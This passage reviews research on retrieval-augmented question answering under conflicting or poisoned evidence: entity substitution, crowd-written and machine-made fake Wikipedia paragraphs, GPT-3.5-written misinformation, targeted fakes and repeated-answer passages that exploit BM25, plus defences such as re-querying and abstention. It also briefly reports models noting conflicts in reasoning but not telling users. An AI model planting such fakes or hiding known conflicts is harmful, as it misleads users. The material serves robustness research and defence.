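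The order of the passages can also affect the answer. In Xie and colleagues' test with one passage on each side, Llama 2 7B kept its remembered answer 33.3% of the time when the passage supporting it came first and 82.8% when that passage came second. Newer models of similar size tend to favor the first passage instead. In *When Evidence Conflicts*, Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026) tested six open models, including Qwen3.5-9B, on 920 yes-or-no health questions, each with one correct and one incorrect web page. Average accuracy was 82.5% with the correct page first and 71.4% with it second. Swapping the pages changed between 11.4% and 25.2% of the answers, depending on the model.

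*NOVA* (2026) describes a method that deliberately trains a model to fall back on its parametric knowledge when passages contradict each other, and to adjust its stated confidence accordingly. Its developers acknowledge that one of the passages may be right and the model's knowledge out of date, but they accept this because they value cautious confidence more than the best possible answer.

### Edits that cancel an answer

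Entity substitution always gives FiD another answer to copy. To test whether FiD takes account of what a passage says about an answer, Chen and colleagues also made edits that remove the passage's support for the original answer without offering another. A program found the main verb in each sentence containing the answer and changed it in one of four ways. In the fourth, the program deleted the verb and a language model filled the gap.

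| Edit | Example | Original answer, every answer sentence edited | Original answer, some left unedited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | the 1995 Bills did not win the AFC East | 71.3% | 86.8% |
| Modal verb | the 1995 Bills might win the AFC East | 84.1% | 92.5% |
| Future tense | the 1995 Bills will win the AFC East | 86.9% | 94.0% |
| Filled gap | the 1995 Bills lost the AFC East | 84.7% | 93.2% |

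The program could not edit sentences whose main word was not a verb, so with 100 passages it reached only about two thirds of the answer mentions. The right-hand column therefore describes mixed evidence, in which some sentences still supported the answer. The column beside it is a stricter test, but it covers only about 15% of the questions FiD had answered correctly. In that column, FiD still gave the old answer 71% of the time after negation. The rate was 74.7% with a single passage, so the amount of text was not why FiD kept the old answer.

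FiD probably understood more than these percentages suggest. A sentence in the future tense still points to 1995 more than to any other year. A language model filling a gap may choose a verb that still supports the answer. Negating the main verb does not always change the answer either. If a sentence mentions a singer's birthplace in passing and then says that he released an album, denying that he released it does not change where he was born. The clear cases are those like the first Bills example, but Chen and colleagues do not count them separately.

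Older extractive readers had the same weakness. *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?* (2020) reports a test that negated the questions instead of the passages, as in "Who didn't invent the telescope?" Readers still gave the original answer between 48% and 94% of the time, except for one trained on SQuAD, which did so under 3% of the time. The study leaves open whether that reader understood negation or had picked up a bias from its training data.

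FiD had also been fine-tuned only on questions with answers, so it had never seen an example in which the right response was to give none. *Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering* (2026) identifies this as the general reason why readers answer without support, since training that scores only answers never penalises an unsupported one. In that study, readers trained on three versions of each question, with supporting, conflicting and irrelevant passages, learned to withhold an answer when the search had found nothing useful, and lost no measurable accuracy on questions with support. Judging whether a partly relevant passage is sufficient remains an open problem, and a negated passage about the right team and year is an example.

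### Confidence and abstention

A reader that cannot settle a conflict could still be useful if its confidence fell, because the system could then warn the user or withhold the answer. Chen and colleagues measured FiD's confidence both by the probability FiD gave to its answer and by the score of a calibrator. The calibrator is a small separate model that uses this probability and FiD's encoder vectors to estimate whether the answer is correct.

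On Natural Questions, the probability fell in 48% of cases when a quarter of the answer-mentioning passages were altered, in 50% when half were altered and in 52% when all were altered, about what would be expected by chance. The calibrator's score fell in 56% to 57% of cases, regardless of how many passages were altered. Both fell more often on TriviaQA, the probability in 62% to 74% of cases and the calibrator's score in 74% to 81%.

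These figures probably compare FiD's confidence in whatever answer it gave before and after the passages were altered. Chen and colleagues describe them as changes in confidence in the correct answer, but that is hard to believe for the case in which they altered every passage. FiD then almost never gave the correct answer, so that answer's probability must have fallen nearly every time. If the first reading is right, FiD was often as confident in a false answer as it had been in the true one.

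The results for negation and the other verb edits have a similar problem. The main text says that the calibrator's score fell in only 30 to 40% of cases, but the appendix gives 63 to 70%. A chart of the score changes fits the appendix better, since it shows that the score usually fell, but not by much.

Next, Chen and colleagues trained calibrators to recognise conflict. For each question that FiD had answered correctly, they paired the original hundred passages with a second set containing two different answers. The calibrator was supposed to accept FiD's answer in the first case and reject it in the second. They made the conflicting sets in three ways:

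- by random substitution in half of the passages that mention the answer;
- by combining passages retrieved for two readings of an ambiguous question, from AmbigQA;
- by combining passages from the 2018 and 2021 editions of Wikipedia, for questions from SituatedQA whose answer had changed.

Only the first method involves false passages. In the others, both answers are or were correct.

| Calibrator trained on | Ordinary questions | Random substitution | AmbigQA | SituatedQA |
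|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions only | 62.9% | 12.6% | 4.5% | 8.3% |
| Random substitution | 63.6% | 98.6% | 13.6% | 28.6% |
| AmbigQA | 59.8% | 42.2% | 87.9% | 79.8% |
| SituatedQA | 59.1% | 37.2% | 40.4% | 92.9% |
| All three | 64.6% | 98.2% | 54.5% | 72.6% |

Each calibrator did well on the kind of conflict it had seen in training. The one trained on random substitution reached 98.6% on random substitutions but 13.6% on AmbigQA. It may have learned to spot traces left by the name-swapping program, which genuine passages do not contain. The calibrators trained on AmbigQA and SituatedQA did better on average across the four tests, even though they had 5,000 and 1,500 training pairs, compared with 36,000 for the random-substitution calibrator.

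The absolute scores are hard to interpret. A calibrator that accepted every answer would score 50% on a set where half should be accepted, yet several calibrators scored far less, and Chen and colleagues do not explain why. Comparing scores within a column is still informative. On the same AmbigQA questions, the calibrator trained on AmbigQA scored 87.9% and the one trained on substitutions scored 13.6%.

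Later work has had more success by comparing the passages directly. *ConflictRAG* (2026) presents a detector that classifies pairs of documents as conflicting or not. It was trained on one dataset and tested on AmbigQA pairs without retraining, where it reached an F1 score of 83.4%, a small drop from its 88.7% on artificial contradictions made from Natural Questions. F1 balances missed conflicts against false alarms, so these scores are not comparable with the calibrators' accuracy.

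Detectors that rely on the reading model's own signals still transfer poorly between different arrangements of passages. Han and colleagues trained one to find confident wrong answers, using the model's confidence together with features of the question and documents. They scored it by how often it ranked a wrong answer as riskier than a right one, where 50% is chance. When the incorrect page came before the correct one, the detector scored 72.5% if its training examples had the same arrangement, while a version meant to work across arrangements scored 58.1%. They also found that the model's average confidence was closer to its accuracy when it was given both pages, with a gap of 8 or 17 points depending on their order, than when it was given only the incorrect page, with a gap of 46 points.

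Telling a model it may abstain helps mainly when the answer is missing. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, gave three small models five passages and told them to abstain if the passages did not contain enough information. When no passage had an answer, the models answered at most 3% of the questions. When one passage stated a false answer and the other four stated none, they answered 41.6%, and 63% of those answers repeated the false one. Setiawan then added a check that made the model abstain whenever its answer from the passages disagreed with a confident answer from memory. This cut the rate to 13.3% but also threw out many correct answers.

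Large commercial models also often fail to mention a conflict. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) tested recent GPT, Claude, Gemini and open-weight models on documents that contradicted what the models had learned, and only about a third of the responses pointed out the contradiction. Gemini and the open-weight models mentioned it more often in their reasoning than in the explanation they gave the user. Responses that mentioned the conflict were much more likely to keep the answer the model had learned.

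### Searching again with different questions

Abstaining gives the user no answer, though another search might find the correct one. Weller, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Against Disinformation Attacks in Open-Domain Question Answering*, start from the redundancy of large collections, where a well-known fact usually appears in several places. If someone changes Barack Obama's birthplace in his own Wikipedia article, the article on his mother, Ann Dunham, may still give the correct one. Searching with a differently worded question may find that article.

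Their method has four steps:

1. FiD answers the question from its hundred retrieved passages as usual.
2. The system counts how many of those passages contain the predicted answer. If more than five do, it accepts the answer and stops.
3. Otherwise, GPT-3 writes about ten very different questions meant to have the same answer. The retriever fetches a hundred passages for each, and FiD answers the original question from each new set.
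4. The system discards every new answer that fails the same count in its own set of passages and takes a majority vote among the rest.

Weller and colleagues call the count Confidence from Answer Redundancy (CAR). It is based only on how often an answer recurs in the text, not on the probability that FiD assigns to it. They chose the threshold of five by trying values on separate questions. In a test on Natural Questions with one altered article, answers that passed the CAR check were correct about 65 percentage points more often than answers that failed it.

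To simulate an attack, they ran Longpre and colleagues' substitution program on between one and a hundred of the retrieved articles, applying it to each whole article instead of a single passage. If a new question led to an altered article, FiD received the altered text. Like Chen and colleagues, they kept only questions that FiD had originally answered correctly, so exact match starts at 100%.

| Altered articles | TriviaQA, FiD alone | TriviaQA, with new searches and CAR | Natural Questions, FiD alone | Natural Questions, with new searches and CAR |
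|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.0% | 90.8% | 50.1% | 63.9% |
| 5 | 61.7% | 71.1% | 17.5% | 29.7% |
| 10 | 49.4% | 62.8% | 9.3% | 18.5% |
| 40 | 20.2% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 13.8% | 33.2% | 2.6% | 9.1% |

The largest gain was 19.4 points, on TriviaQA with a hundred altered articles. At that level, every passage the original search returned that had contained the answer was altered. This was already nearly true at forty articles, because one article supplies several passages. On Natural Questions, FiD lost half its correct answers when a single article was altered, and the method recovered fewer than a third of those. The method also helped ATLAS, a later reader that combines passages in its decoder as FiD does. With a hundred altered articles, it raised ATLAS's score on TriviaQA from 29.3% to 47.2%.

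In one of their examples, the question is which river Ed Stafford, a former British soldier, was the first person to walk the full length of. The altered article about him named the "Panthers River", and FiD answered "Panthers". The new question "What river did Ed Stafford cross in 2010?" moved an unaltered article about the expedition up in the search results, and FiD answered "Amazon". Both articles were near the top of both searches, so changing their order was enough to change the answer in this case. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding about the influence of the highest-ranked passages.

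The new passages contributed little when few articles were altered and mattered most when the original passages were thoroughly corrupted. Weller and colleagues also ran a version of their method that gave FiD the new questions with the original passages. With one altered article, FiD scored 89.7% on TriviaQA and 65.3% on Natural Questions, about the same as with the full method. With a hundred, it scored only 19.2% and 4.4%.

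The count is essential because GPT-3's questions are not always equivalent to the original. For "In which year did Picasso die?", it generated questions about his age at death and the cause of death. Searching with these questions can still find useful articles, but not always. A majority vote over the answers from all the new searches scored 83.8% on TriviaQA with one altered article, which is worse than unmodified FiD.

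FiD still answered some questions correctly with a hundred articles altered, for reasons unrelated to searching. Weller and colleagues examined 20 of its correct answers to TriviaQA questions at that level. In 13 of them, FiD had used its memory, for example to place Dubrovnik in Croatia. In the other seven, the program that altered the articles had missed a variant of the answer. For example, it had replaced "the Charleston" as the name of a dance but left "Charleston".

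### When counting mentions fails

A false answer that appears in more than five passages passes the count just as a true one does, so the system doesn't run the new searches. A typical Natural Questions item has about seventeen mentions of the answer, and altering six passages in the same way could be enough to prevent those searches. This is probably one reason the gains on Natural Questions were small in absolute terms when many articles were altered.

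If only two passages in the collection mention an obscure fact, the correct answer appears too rarely to pass the count and may lose to a more common answer from another search. Weller and colleagues acknowledge that their method will work less well for little-known subjects and cannot help if no passage has the correct answer. They argue that attackers mostly choose famous subjects, such as Donald Trump, whose vandalised Wikipedia article once supplied answers for Apple's Siri.

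The count also includes any passage that contains the answer's words, whether or not the passage supports the answer. *Evidentiality-guided Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2021) includes a manual check of 20 Natural Questions items for which at least one of DPR's top three passages contained the answer. In 30% of these cases, the passages with the answer gave no evidence for it. The sample is small, but Chen and colleagues used the same kind of match to calculate their average of 16.7 passages, so the number that supported the answer was probably lower.

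The simulated attack also favoured the defence. It altered only articles that the original question had retrieved, so every article that a new question added was accurate. An attacker who spread the falsehood more widely would remove that advantage. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) reports that defences based on paraphrasing work against false documents whose wording a program has optimised into odd strings, but fail against ones that read like ordinary text.

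The method is fairly cheap to run. It needs one extra call to a language model, which Weller and colleagues estimate costs about $0.0002 with ChatGPT, and up to ten more searches and runs of FiD. Questions written by Vicuna, an open model, worked about as well as GPT-3's. Even a single new question brought some improvement.

When a fact has changed, more searching can make a wrong answer more likely. After an election, the article on the office may name the new holder while dozens of others still name the old one. Counting mentions then favours the outdated answer, and it gives an official record no more weight than a page that copied it years ago.

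## Extractive readers given fake Wikipedia articles

Weller and colleagues edited existing articles, replacing the accurate versions. An attacker can also add false documents and leave the true ones in place, which researchers call corpus pollution. A false document can then mislead the reader model only if the retriever selects it, and it may do harm during retrieval or reading.

Pan, Chen and colleagues began studying false passages at about the same time as Longpre and colleagues. They used extractive readers, and the first version of their paper, *CONTRAQA* (2021), had no retriever. Each reader received a genuine SQuAD paragraph and four fake versions of it in random order, and exact match fell by 20 to 30 points. The revised version, *Attacking Open-domain Question Answering by Injecting Misinformation* (2023), added the fakes to a collection that a retriever had to search.

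### The fakes and the collection

The collection held one million Wikipedia paragraphs. BM25 retrieved five for each question, and a reader trained on SQuAD marked the answer. The five readers tested were built on the pretrained language models RoBERTa, SpanBERT, Longformer, ELECTRA and DeBERTaV3, of which DeBERTaV3 was the strongest.

Crowd workers wrote some of the fakes by editing genuine paragraphs. They had to change important facts in several places and keep the result fluent and believable. One worker changed a sentence about Nikola Tesla's working hours from "every day" to "every day but Sunday".

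A program made the rest. It hid a phrase and had BART, a language model trained to restore damaged text, fill the gap with something different, then repeated this elsewhere in the paragraph. One version hid any grammatical phrase and another hid only names, dates and the like. In a paragraph on Super Bowl 50, the program moved the game from 7 February 2016 in Santa Clara, California, to 7 December 2015 at "the Bank of America Stadium in Denver, Colorado". (That stadium is in Charlotte, North Carolina.)

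These fakes were untargeted, meaning they were made without a particular question in mind. Pan, Chen and colleagues then made fakes aimed at the test questions. The table gives their results for DeBERTaV3. The first two columns of figures show how often BM25's top five passages included the true passage and how often they included a fake with a false answer to the question.

| Fakes added to the collection | True passage in top five | False answer in top five | Exact match with BM25 | Exact match with ColBERTv2 |
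|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.0% | – | 62.3% | 67.5% |
| Written by crowd workers | 74.2% | 44.6% | 58.2% | 59.0% |
| Machine-made, any phrase | 49.5% | 46.5% | 50.9% | 49.2% |
| Machine-made, names and dates | 48.9% | 48.8% | 48.7% | 46.4% |
| All untargeted fakes | 45.6% | 53.5% | 48.1% | 45.5% |
| Aimed at the test questions | 45.7% | 72.9% | 29.5% | 28.9% |

Averaged over the five readers, exact match fell by 7.7% of its original value with the crowd workers' fakes and by 53.2% with the targeted ones. The fakes made up between 0.2% and 4.0% of the collection. Even at 0.2%, the reader received a false answer for nearly half the questions, because the fakes were about the same subjects as the questions. Their share of the collection is therefore a poor measure of the danger. *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models* describes tests with even smaller shares,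 using text written by GPT-3.5.

Using a better retriever did not protect against the fakes. Pan, Chen and colleagues took ColBERTv2, which compares vectors as DPR does, and trained it further on SQuAD. It beat BM25 by five points on the clean collection but fell slightly behind BM25 on the collection with targeted fakes. They suggest that a retriever better at finding relevant passages is also better at finding relevant fakes.

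### What an extractive reader can do with a contradiction

Suppose someone asks which team won Super Bowl 50. The true paragraph names the Denver Broncos, and a crowd worker's version replaces them with the San Francisco 49ers. In the 2021 experiments, the system scored the best span in each paragraph separately and returned the highest-scoring span.

That score measures how well a span fits the question. "San Francisco 49ers" fits a question about a winning team as well as "Denver Broncos" does, and the words around the two names are almost identical. Small differences in wording elsewhere in the paragraph may determine which name scores higher. Pretraining could also raise the familiar answer's score, since DeBERTaV3 was trained on a great deal of text before SQuAD, but these experiments did not test for that.

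The reader also cannot report that the paragraphs disagree. It always outputs a span, and it was never trained to abstain, because the version of SQuAD used for training has an answer in every paragraph. A generative reader such as FiD could be trained to write "unknown". When every passage is wrong, an extractive reader cannot answer from memory instead, as Longpre and colleagues confirmed with entity substitution.

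### Displacement and reading error

Fakes can lower the score in two ways. In displacement, they push the true passage out of the top five, so the reader never receives it. In a reading error, the reader receives the true passage but still selects a false answer. A better reader can reduce only reading errors, because it cannot recover a passage that the retriever left out.

Fakes can displace true passages because BM25 scores passages by matching words. A fake that changes a few phrases keeps most of those words, so it scores about as well as the original. A single fake can push the original down by only one place, but several can push it out of the top five. The crowd workers' fakes numbered about 2,000 (0.2% of a million), or roughly one for each paragraph in SQuAD's development set, which is probably why they displaced so few true passages.

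Those fakes pushed the true passage out of the top five for only 1.8% of the questions, but exact match fell by 4.1 points. The loss of true passages can therefore explain less than half of the fall. Most of the rest must have come from reading errors, unless the fakes also pushed out other passages that contained the answer.

The targeted fakes displaced many more true passages and caused many more reading errors. The share of the damage due to each can be estimated by assuming that DeBERTaV3 answered correctly only when it had the true passage. On the clean collection, it had that passage for 76.0% of questions and answered 62.3% correctly, a success rate of 82%. With the targeted fakes, it had the true passage for 45.7% of questions. At the same success rate, exact match would have been about 37.5%, but it was 29.5%. On this estimate, displacement caused about 25 of the 33 points lost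 and reading errors caused 8. The share for displacement is probably too high, since the reader must sometimes have found the right answer in another passage.

With all the untargeted fakes in the collection, DeBERTaV3 answered 48.1% of questions correctly but received the true passage for only 45.6%. Since it can only copy answers from the passages it receives, it must have found some correct answers in other passages, and many of those were probably fakes. For example, a fake version of the Super Bowl paragraph with the wrong date and stadium may still name the right winner, so it does no harm when the question is about the winner, even if it displaces the original.

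In the table, the true passage was in the top five equally often with all the untargeted fakes and with the targeted ones, but exact match was 48.1% with the untargeted fakes and 29.5% with the targeted ones. Displacement of the true passage cannot explain that gap of nearly 19 points, but reading errors may not explain all of it either. When the true passage was missing, an untargeted fake might still supply the correct answer, while a targeted fake was made to supply a false one.

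In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) report that when AI-written pages in the style of search-engine marketing made up 67% of the pool, they supplied more than 80% of what search users would see, but answer accuracy stayed stable. The pages were well written and not deliberately false. Yu and colleagues worry mainly about the loss of independent sources, which accuracy does not measure.

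### A test with the true passage always present

Pan, Chen and colleagues isolated reading errors in a separate test of 500 questions. They gave the readers each question with its true paragraph and three fake versions of it, one written by a crowd worker and one by each of the program's two versions. Because the true paragraph was always included, the fakes could not displace it. For comparison, the same readers also got the true paragraph with three random Wikipedia passages in place of the fakes. The researchers also gave the questions to crowd workers.

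| Reader | True passage and three random ones | True passage and three fakes | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTaV3 | 87.3% | 75.0% | 12.3 |
| Longformer | 82.8% | 67.8% | 15.0 |
| ELECTRA | 78.3% | 64.2% | 14.1 |
| SpanBERT | 81.7% | 64.0% | 17.7 |
| RoBERTa | 77.1% | 61.2% | 15.9 |
| Crowd workers | 86.6% | 69.1% | 17.4 |

This is the study's clearest evidence that readers adopt false answers when the correct one is available. RoBERTa lost nearly 16 points and DeBERTaV3 about 12. Targeted fakes would probably cause larger drops, since these were untargeted and some must have left the relevant answer unchanged. Subtracting these drops from the results for the million paragraphs would not give the effect of displacement, because the mix of passages was different.

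The people's scores fell about as much as SpanBERT's and were lower than DeBERTaV3's when fakes were present. Someone who doesn't know who won Super Bowl 50 has little basis for choosing between two equally fluent accounts of it, so some of these errors may reflect missing information more than poor reading. Outside the test, a person could look for another source, which none of the five readers could do.

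*RAGStress* (2026), a newer benchmark, makes a similar comparison with generative models. It reports that five models scored between 98.6% and 100% with clean passages. False or contradictory passages lowered their scores by 10 to 71 points on average, depending on the model and the type of corruption, while passages that were only made less relevant lowered them by at most 5. Several models did worse with false text than with no passages.

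### More fakes, and who wrote them

Adding more fakes to the million paragraphs steadily lowered DeBERTaV3's score. The score fell much faster with targeted fakes than with untargeted ones with altered names, so an attacker who knows the questions needs fewer documents to do the same damage.

The 2021 and 2023 versions disagree about whether people or machines write more deceptive fakes. In 2021, Pan, Chen and colleagues concluded that machine-made fakes were generally worse than those by people, who were better at subtle edits. In 2023, they traced each wrong answer in the test with three fakes per question to its source passage, and most came from machine-made fakes. But two of the three fakes were machine-made, so most wrong answers would be expected to come from them even if all three were equally deceptive. The result supports their more modest claim that people had no advantage.

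The results for the million paragraphs cannot settle the matter either. Exact match was about 9 points lower with machine-altered names than with the crowd workers' fakes, but the two collections differed in how often the fakes displaced the true passage.

Pan, Chen and colleagues give a good reason why human skill did not help. Most SQuAD questions ask for a single name, date or phrase, so replacing that phrase is enough to produce a wrong answer. Carefully swapping "former" and "latter" in a comparison of two theories has no effect if the question asks for a date. The researchers acknowledge that machine-made fakes may look more dangerous on such questions than on those that need more reasoning.

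### The same problem in fact-checking

Automated fact-checkers also retrieve passages, but they judge claims instead of answering questions. *Synthetic Disinformation Attacks on Automated Fact Verification Systems* (Du, Bosselut and Manning, 2022) tested several on FEVER, a set of claims to check against Wikipedia. The tests used claims that Wikipedia either refutes or neither supports nor refutes. GROVER, a language model trained to write news articles, wrote false documents to support these claims. The accuracy of one fact-checker, CorefBERT, fell from 73.1% to 28.6%.

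Du and colleagues also ran a control that would have been useful in the question-answering study. They replaced the false sentences that their system had retrieved with random ones from Wikipedia, which displaced the same evidence but did not support the claim. On refuted claims, the score of another fact-checker, KGAT, fell by 30.1 points with the false sentences and 6.6 with the random ones. On claims without enough evidence, it fell by 53.4 and 7.7 points. Most of the drop therefore came from the content of the false sentences.

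Displacement seems to matter less here than it did for DeBERTaV3, possibly because the tasks differ. Without the true passage, an extractive reader usually has no correct answer to copy, but a fact-checker can still pick the right verdict from its short list. And when a claim lacked enough evidence to begin with, there was no decisive evidence to displace.

The attack did not work on true claims. Du and colleagues used GROVER to generate documents meant to refute these claims, but KGAT's accuracy rose slightly, from 86.2% to 87.5%, because the documents often failed to contradict the claim.

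Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*, added false evidence only to the collection used in training and kept the test evidence clean. False sentences made up 7.4% of one training collection but up to 35.2% of the retrieved evidence, and the fact-checker's F1 score fell by as much as 46.9% of its original value. This drop shows that false evidence in training can harm a fact-checker, but it doesn't measure how a trained one responds to a false passage.

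Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Facade of Truth*, gave false evidence directly to newer models. They asked GPT-5 to rate its belief in subtly false claims from 1 to 5. Its average rating was 1.9 without evidence and 1.7 with fabricated evidence produced by an earlier method. The average rose to 3.9 with evidence that GPT-4.1 had repeatedly revised to remove conflicts with well-known facts.

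## FiD and GPT-3.5 given misinformation written by a language model

GPT-3.5 can write a whole article around a false answer, whereas the program behind many of Pan, Chen and colleagues' fakes could only fill gaps in genuine paragraphs. In *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models*, Pan and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to write such articles, added them to two collections, and tested FiD and GPT-3.5 as readers. They estimated that a 200-word fake cost between one and four cents, so one for each of their 1,500 Natural Questions items would have cost an attacker $15 to $60.

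### Four kinds of text

An attacker first needs a false answer, so Pan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 make five attempts at a short, plausible one for each question, then picked one at random from those that matched no accepted answer. For the question about Anthony Fauci and vaccine effectiveness, the accepted answers start at 70 percent and the false answer was "50 percent". GPT-3.5 then wrote four kinds of text.

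| Kind (and Pan and colleagues' name for it) | What GPT-3.5 received | Result for the Fauci question |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided article (GenRead) | The question | An article stating that 50% would satisfy him but that 70–75% would be ideal |
| Supporting article (CtrlGen) | The question and the false answer | An article stating that he hoped for at least 50% |
| Revised article (Revise) | The question, the false answer and a genuine article | A news story on Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, with its figures changed to 50% |
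| Restated answer (Reit) | The question and the false answer | Ten sentences that each give 50% in different words |

The unguided article represents misinformation published by accident, when someone asks a model for background on a question and posts the result without checking it. Many such articles are accurate, so only some of them are misinformation. The other three kinds represent deliberate misinformation. A restated answer doesn't look like an article, and someone would plant it only to mislead a machine.

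Pan and colleagues drew 1,500 questions at random from the Natural Questions test set and used the usual 21 million Wikipedia passages. Their second set, CovidNews, has 1,534 questions about COVID-19 news from 2020 and uses a collection of 3.3 million news passages. They added one document for each question and tested each kind of text separately. The documents averaged between one and three 100-word passages. The additions made up at most 0.02% of the Wikipedia collection and about 0.1% of the news collection, a smaller share than in any of Pan, Chen and colleagues' tests, but each added document addressed one of the test questions.

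### Scores on Natural Questions

The table shows exact match with DPR as the retriever and the share of questions for which the reader received at least one added passage. The shares come from an appendix to the study.

| Text added | FiD, exact match | Added text among FiD's 100 passages | GPT-3.5, exact match | Added text among GPT-3.5's 10 passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7% | – | 37.1% | – |
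| Unguided articles | 47.4% | 92.7% | 35.1% | 63.1% |
| Supporting articles | 42.3% | 82.3% | 30.1% | 49.7% |
| Revised articles | 42.8% | 91.9% | 27.3% | 67.1% |
| Restated answers | 30.5% | 77.3% | 23.7% | 48.9% |

FiD lost 39% of its original score when given restated answers, although each one supplied only about two passages and FiD read a hundred. GPT-3.5 lost 36%. Supporting articles lowered FiD's score by 15% and GPT-3.5's by 19%, and revised articles lowered them by 14% and 26%. Unguided articles lowered each reader's score by only about two points, probably because so many of the articles were accurate. These scores don't show how often the readers gave the planted answer.

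We can't tell from the scores which reader was more easily misled, because the two received different numbers of passages. Two fakes make up a larger share of ten passages than of a hundred, but a fake is also more likely to turn up among a hundred. GPT-3.5 was also reading text it had written, which might have made it easier to mislead. But this was probably not the main cause of its drop, because FiD hadn't written the fakes and its score fell about as much with the restated answers.

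### How much of the damage came from retrieval

Displacement of real passages by fakes can explain very little of FiD's fall here, though it seems to have caused most of the harm in the test with a million paragraphs and targeted fakes. FiD reads a hundred passages, of which 17 on average mention the answer, and adding one to three fakes pushes out only the last one to three. Displacement may have mattered more for GPT-3.5. The first passage with the answer came at rank 8 on average, so a fake near the top could sometimes push the only correct passage out of the ten that GPT-3.5 reads.

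Retrieval also determines whether the reader receives the fake. With DPR, restated answers did the most damage even though they reached fewer questions than any other kind of fake, so their advantage must have come mainly after retrieval. Pan and colleagues suggest that the reader treats the repetition as a large amount of evidence. A restated answer puts the false answer beside the question's own words in every sentence, while a revised article may give it only once or twice among many details from the original.

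With BM25, the retriever that matches words, the results were worse.

| Text added | FiD, exact match | Added text among FiD's 100 passages | GPT-3.5, exact match | Added text among GPT-3.5's 10 passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2% | – | 28.2% | – |
| Unguided articles | 39.3% | 83.0% | 28.3% | 57.9% |
| Supporting articles | 32.9% | 54.6% | 22.6% | 29.4% |
| Revised articles | 32.4% | 93.5% | 19.2% | 72.5% |
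| Restated answers | 14.6% | 99.0% | 3.5% | 96.8% |

GPT-3.5's score fell from 28.2% to 3.5%, the largest proportional drop in the study. It lost 87% of its score, or about 370 of the 423 questions it had answered correctly. Ten sentences that repeat a question's words are close to ideal for BM25. It put a restated answer in the top ten for nearly every question, while DPR did so for about half.

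BM25's more frequent retrieval of fakes explains a good part of the gap between the two retrievers, but the exact share is uncertain. If the questions GPT-3.5 could answer were as likely as the rest to have a fake retrieved, then among the questions where a restated answer reached it, GPT-3.5 lost about 74% of its correct answers with DPR and 90% with BM25. On these figures, BM25 did more damage mostly because it delivered the fakes about twice as often. The 74% is probably too high, though, because a question that is easy to find true passages for may also be easy to find fakes for. The questions GPT-3.5 could answer must have had fakes retrieved more often than the rest on CovidNews, where GPT-3.5 with DPR lost 33% of its correct answers to supporting articles even though only 19% of the questions had one in the top ten.

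Later studies support some of these findings. When Yu and colleagues put deliberately harmful pages in the pool, exposure to harmful content was about 19% with BM25 and lower with rankers built on language models. *MIRAGE* (2026) tests reading separately from retrieval. It starts with a fixed set of retrieved passages, uses GPT-4o mini to insert at least one factual error into some or all of them while keeping most of the wording, and compares answers from the clean, mixed and fully altered sets. The number of passages and their subjects stay the same, so the altered passages don't have to compete to be retrieved.

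### Questions about COVID-19 news

FiD with DPR scored 23.6% on CovidNews before generated text was added. Its score fell to 15.7% with supporting articles, 19.3% with revised articles and 11.7% with restated answers, relative drops of 34%, 18% and 50%. Even unguided articles lowered its score by 15%. With BM25, unguided articles lowered FiD's score by 35% and GPT-3.5's by 39%. On Natural Questions, they lowered FiD's score by 5% and did not lower GPT-3.5's. Pan and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 made more errors when writing about recent news because its training relied heavily on Wikipedia.

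For the deliberate fakes, they propose that questions without much reliable evidence are easier to manipulate, and their measurements fit this. The hundred passages that DPR retrieved included the answer for 57.8% of CovidNews questions and 82.7% of Natural Questions items. The news passages also mentioned the answer less often (12 times on average, compared with 17) and later (first at about rank 18, compared with rank 8). The strongest evidence comes from supporting articles, which reached FiD for only 40% of CovidNews questions, about half the rate on Natural Questions, yet caused a proportional loss more than twice as large. However, the sets differ in other ways, including that FiD had trained on Natural Questions and not on news.

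The COVID-19 topic does not seem to be the reason. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) reports that newer models resisted false documents better on questions about COVID-19 than on general health questions. A likely reason is that they saw a lot of misinformation about the pandemic in training. False documents still misled models of every size and design in that study.

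### The explanation from clean training data

Pan and colleagues say they expected these losses. In their view, question-answering systems "trained on pristine data" look for passages that seem relevant, "without the capacity to discern the veracity of that information". The description fits how DPR and FiD learned, but none of the experiments here tests whether that training caused the losses. The researchers would have needed to train the same reader on clean and on polluted passages and compare the two. They used the released versions of DPR and FiD and could not retrain GPT-3.5.

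Two of their results fit the claim poorly. BM25 is a formula with no training data, yet it retrieved the restated answers more often than DPR did. GPT-3.5 was included partly because its training was much broader than FiD's, yet it lost about as much. Neither result refutes the explanation, because BM25's weakness may have a different cause from the reader's, and broad training does not necessarily include practice with contradictory passages.

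### Reading more passages

Pan and colleagues tested a simple defence, which is to give the reader more passages to dilute the fake ones. This made little difference to the share of its clean score that each reader lost, averaged over both retrievers and both sets of questions, and sometimes made the loss worse. They could test GPT-3.5 with ten passages at most because of its limited input length.

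They explain this with Chen and colleagues' finding that FiD relies on a few highly relevant passages, so genuine text further down the list adds little. Another possible reason is that a longer list, although it makes each fake a smaller part of the evidence, also brings fakes to questions that would otherwise have had none. Their appendix reports that, with DPR, a restated answer was among the top ten passages for 49% of Natural Questions items and among the top hundred for 77%. The researchers compared each polluted score with the clean score for the same number of passages, so a longer list could still have raised the number of correct answers overall.

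Yigit-Sert (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, gave GPT-4o three passages per question and varied how many were false. The 100 questions came from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions, and Llama 3.1 8B wrote the false passages. GPT-4o answered 74 of the questions correctly with no passages. It got 28 of those 74 wrong when given three genuine passages, 31 when one of the three was false, 34 when two were false, and 42 when all three were false.

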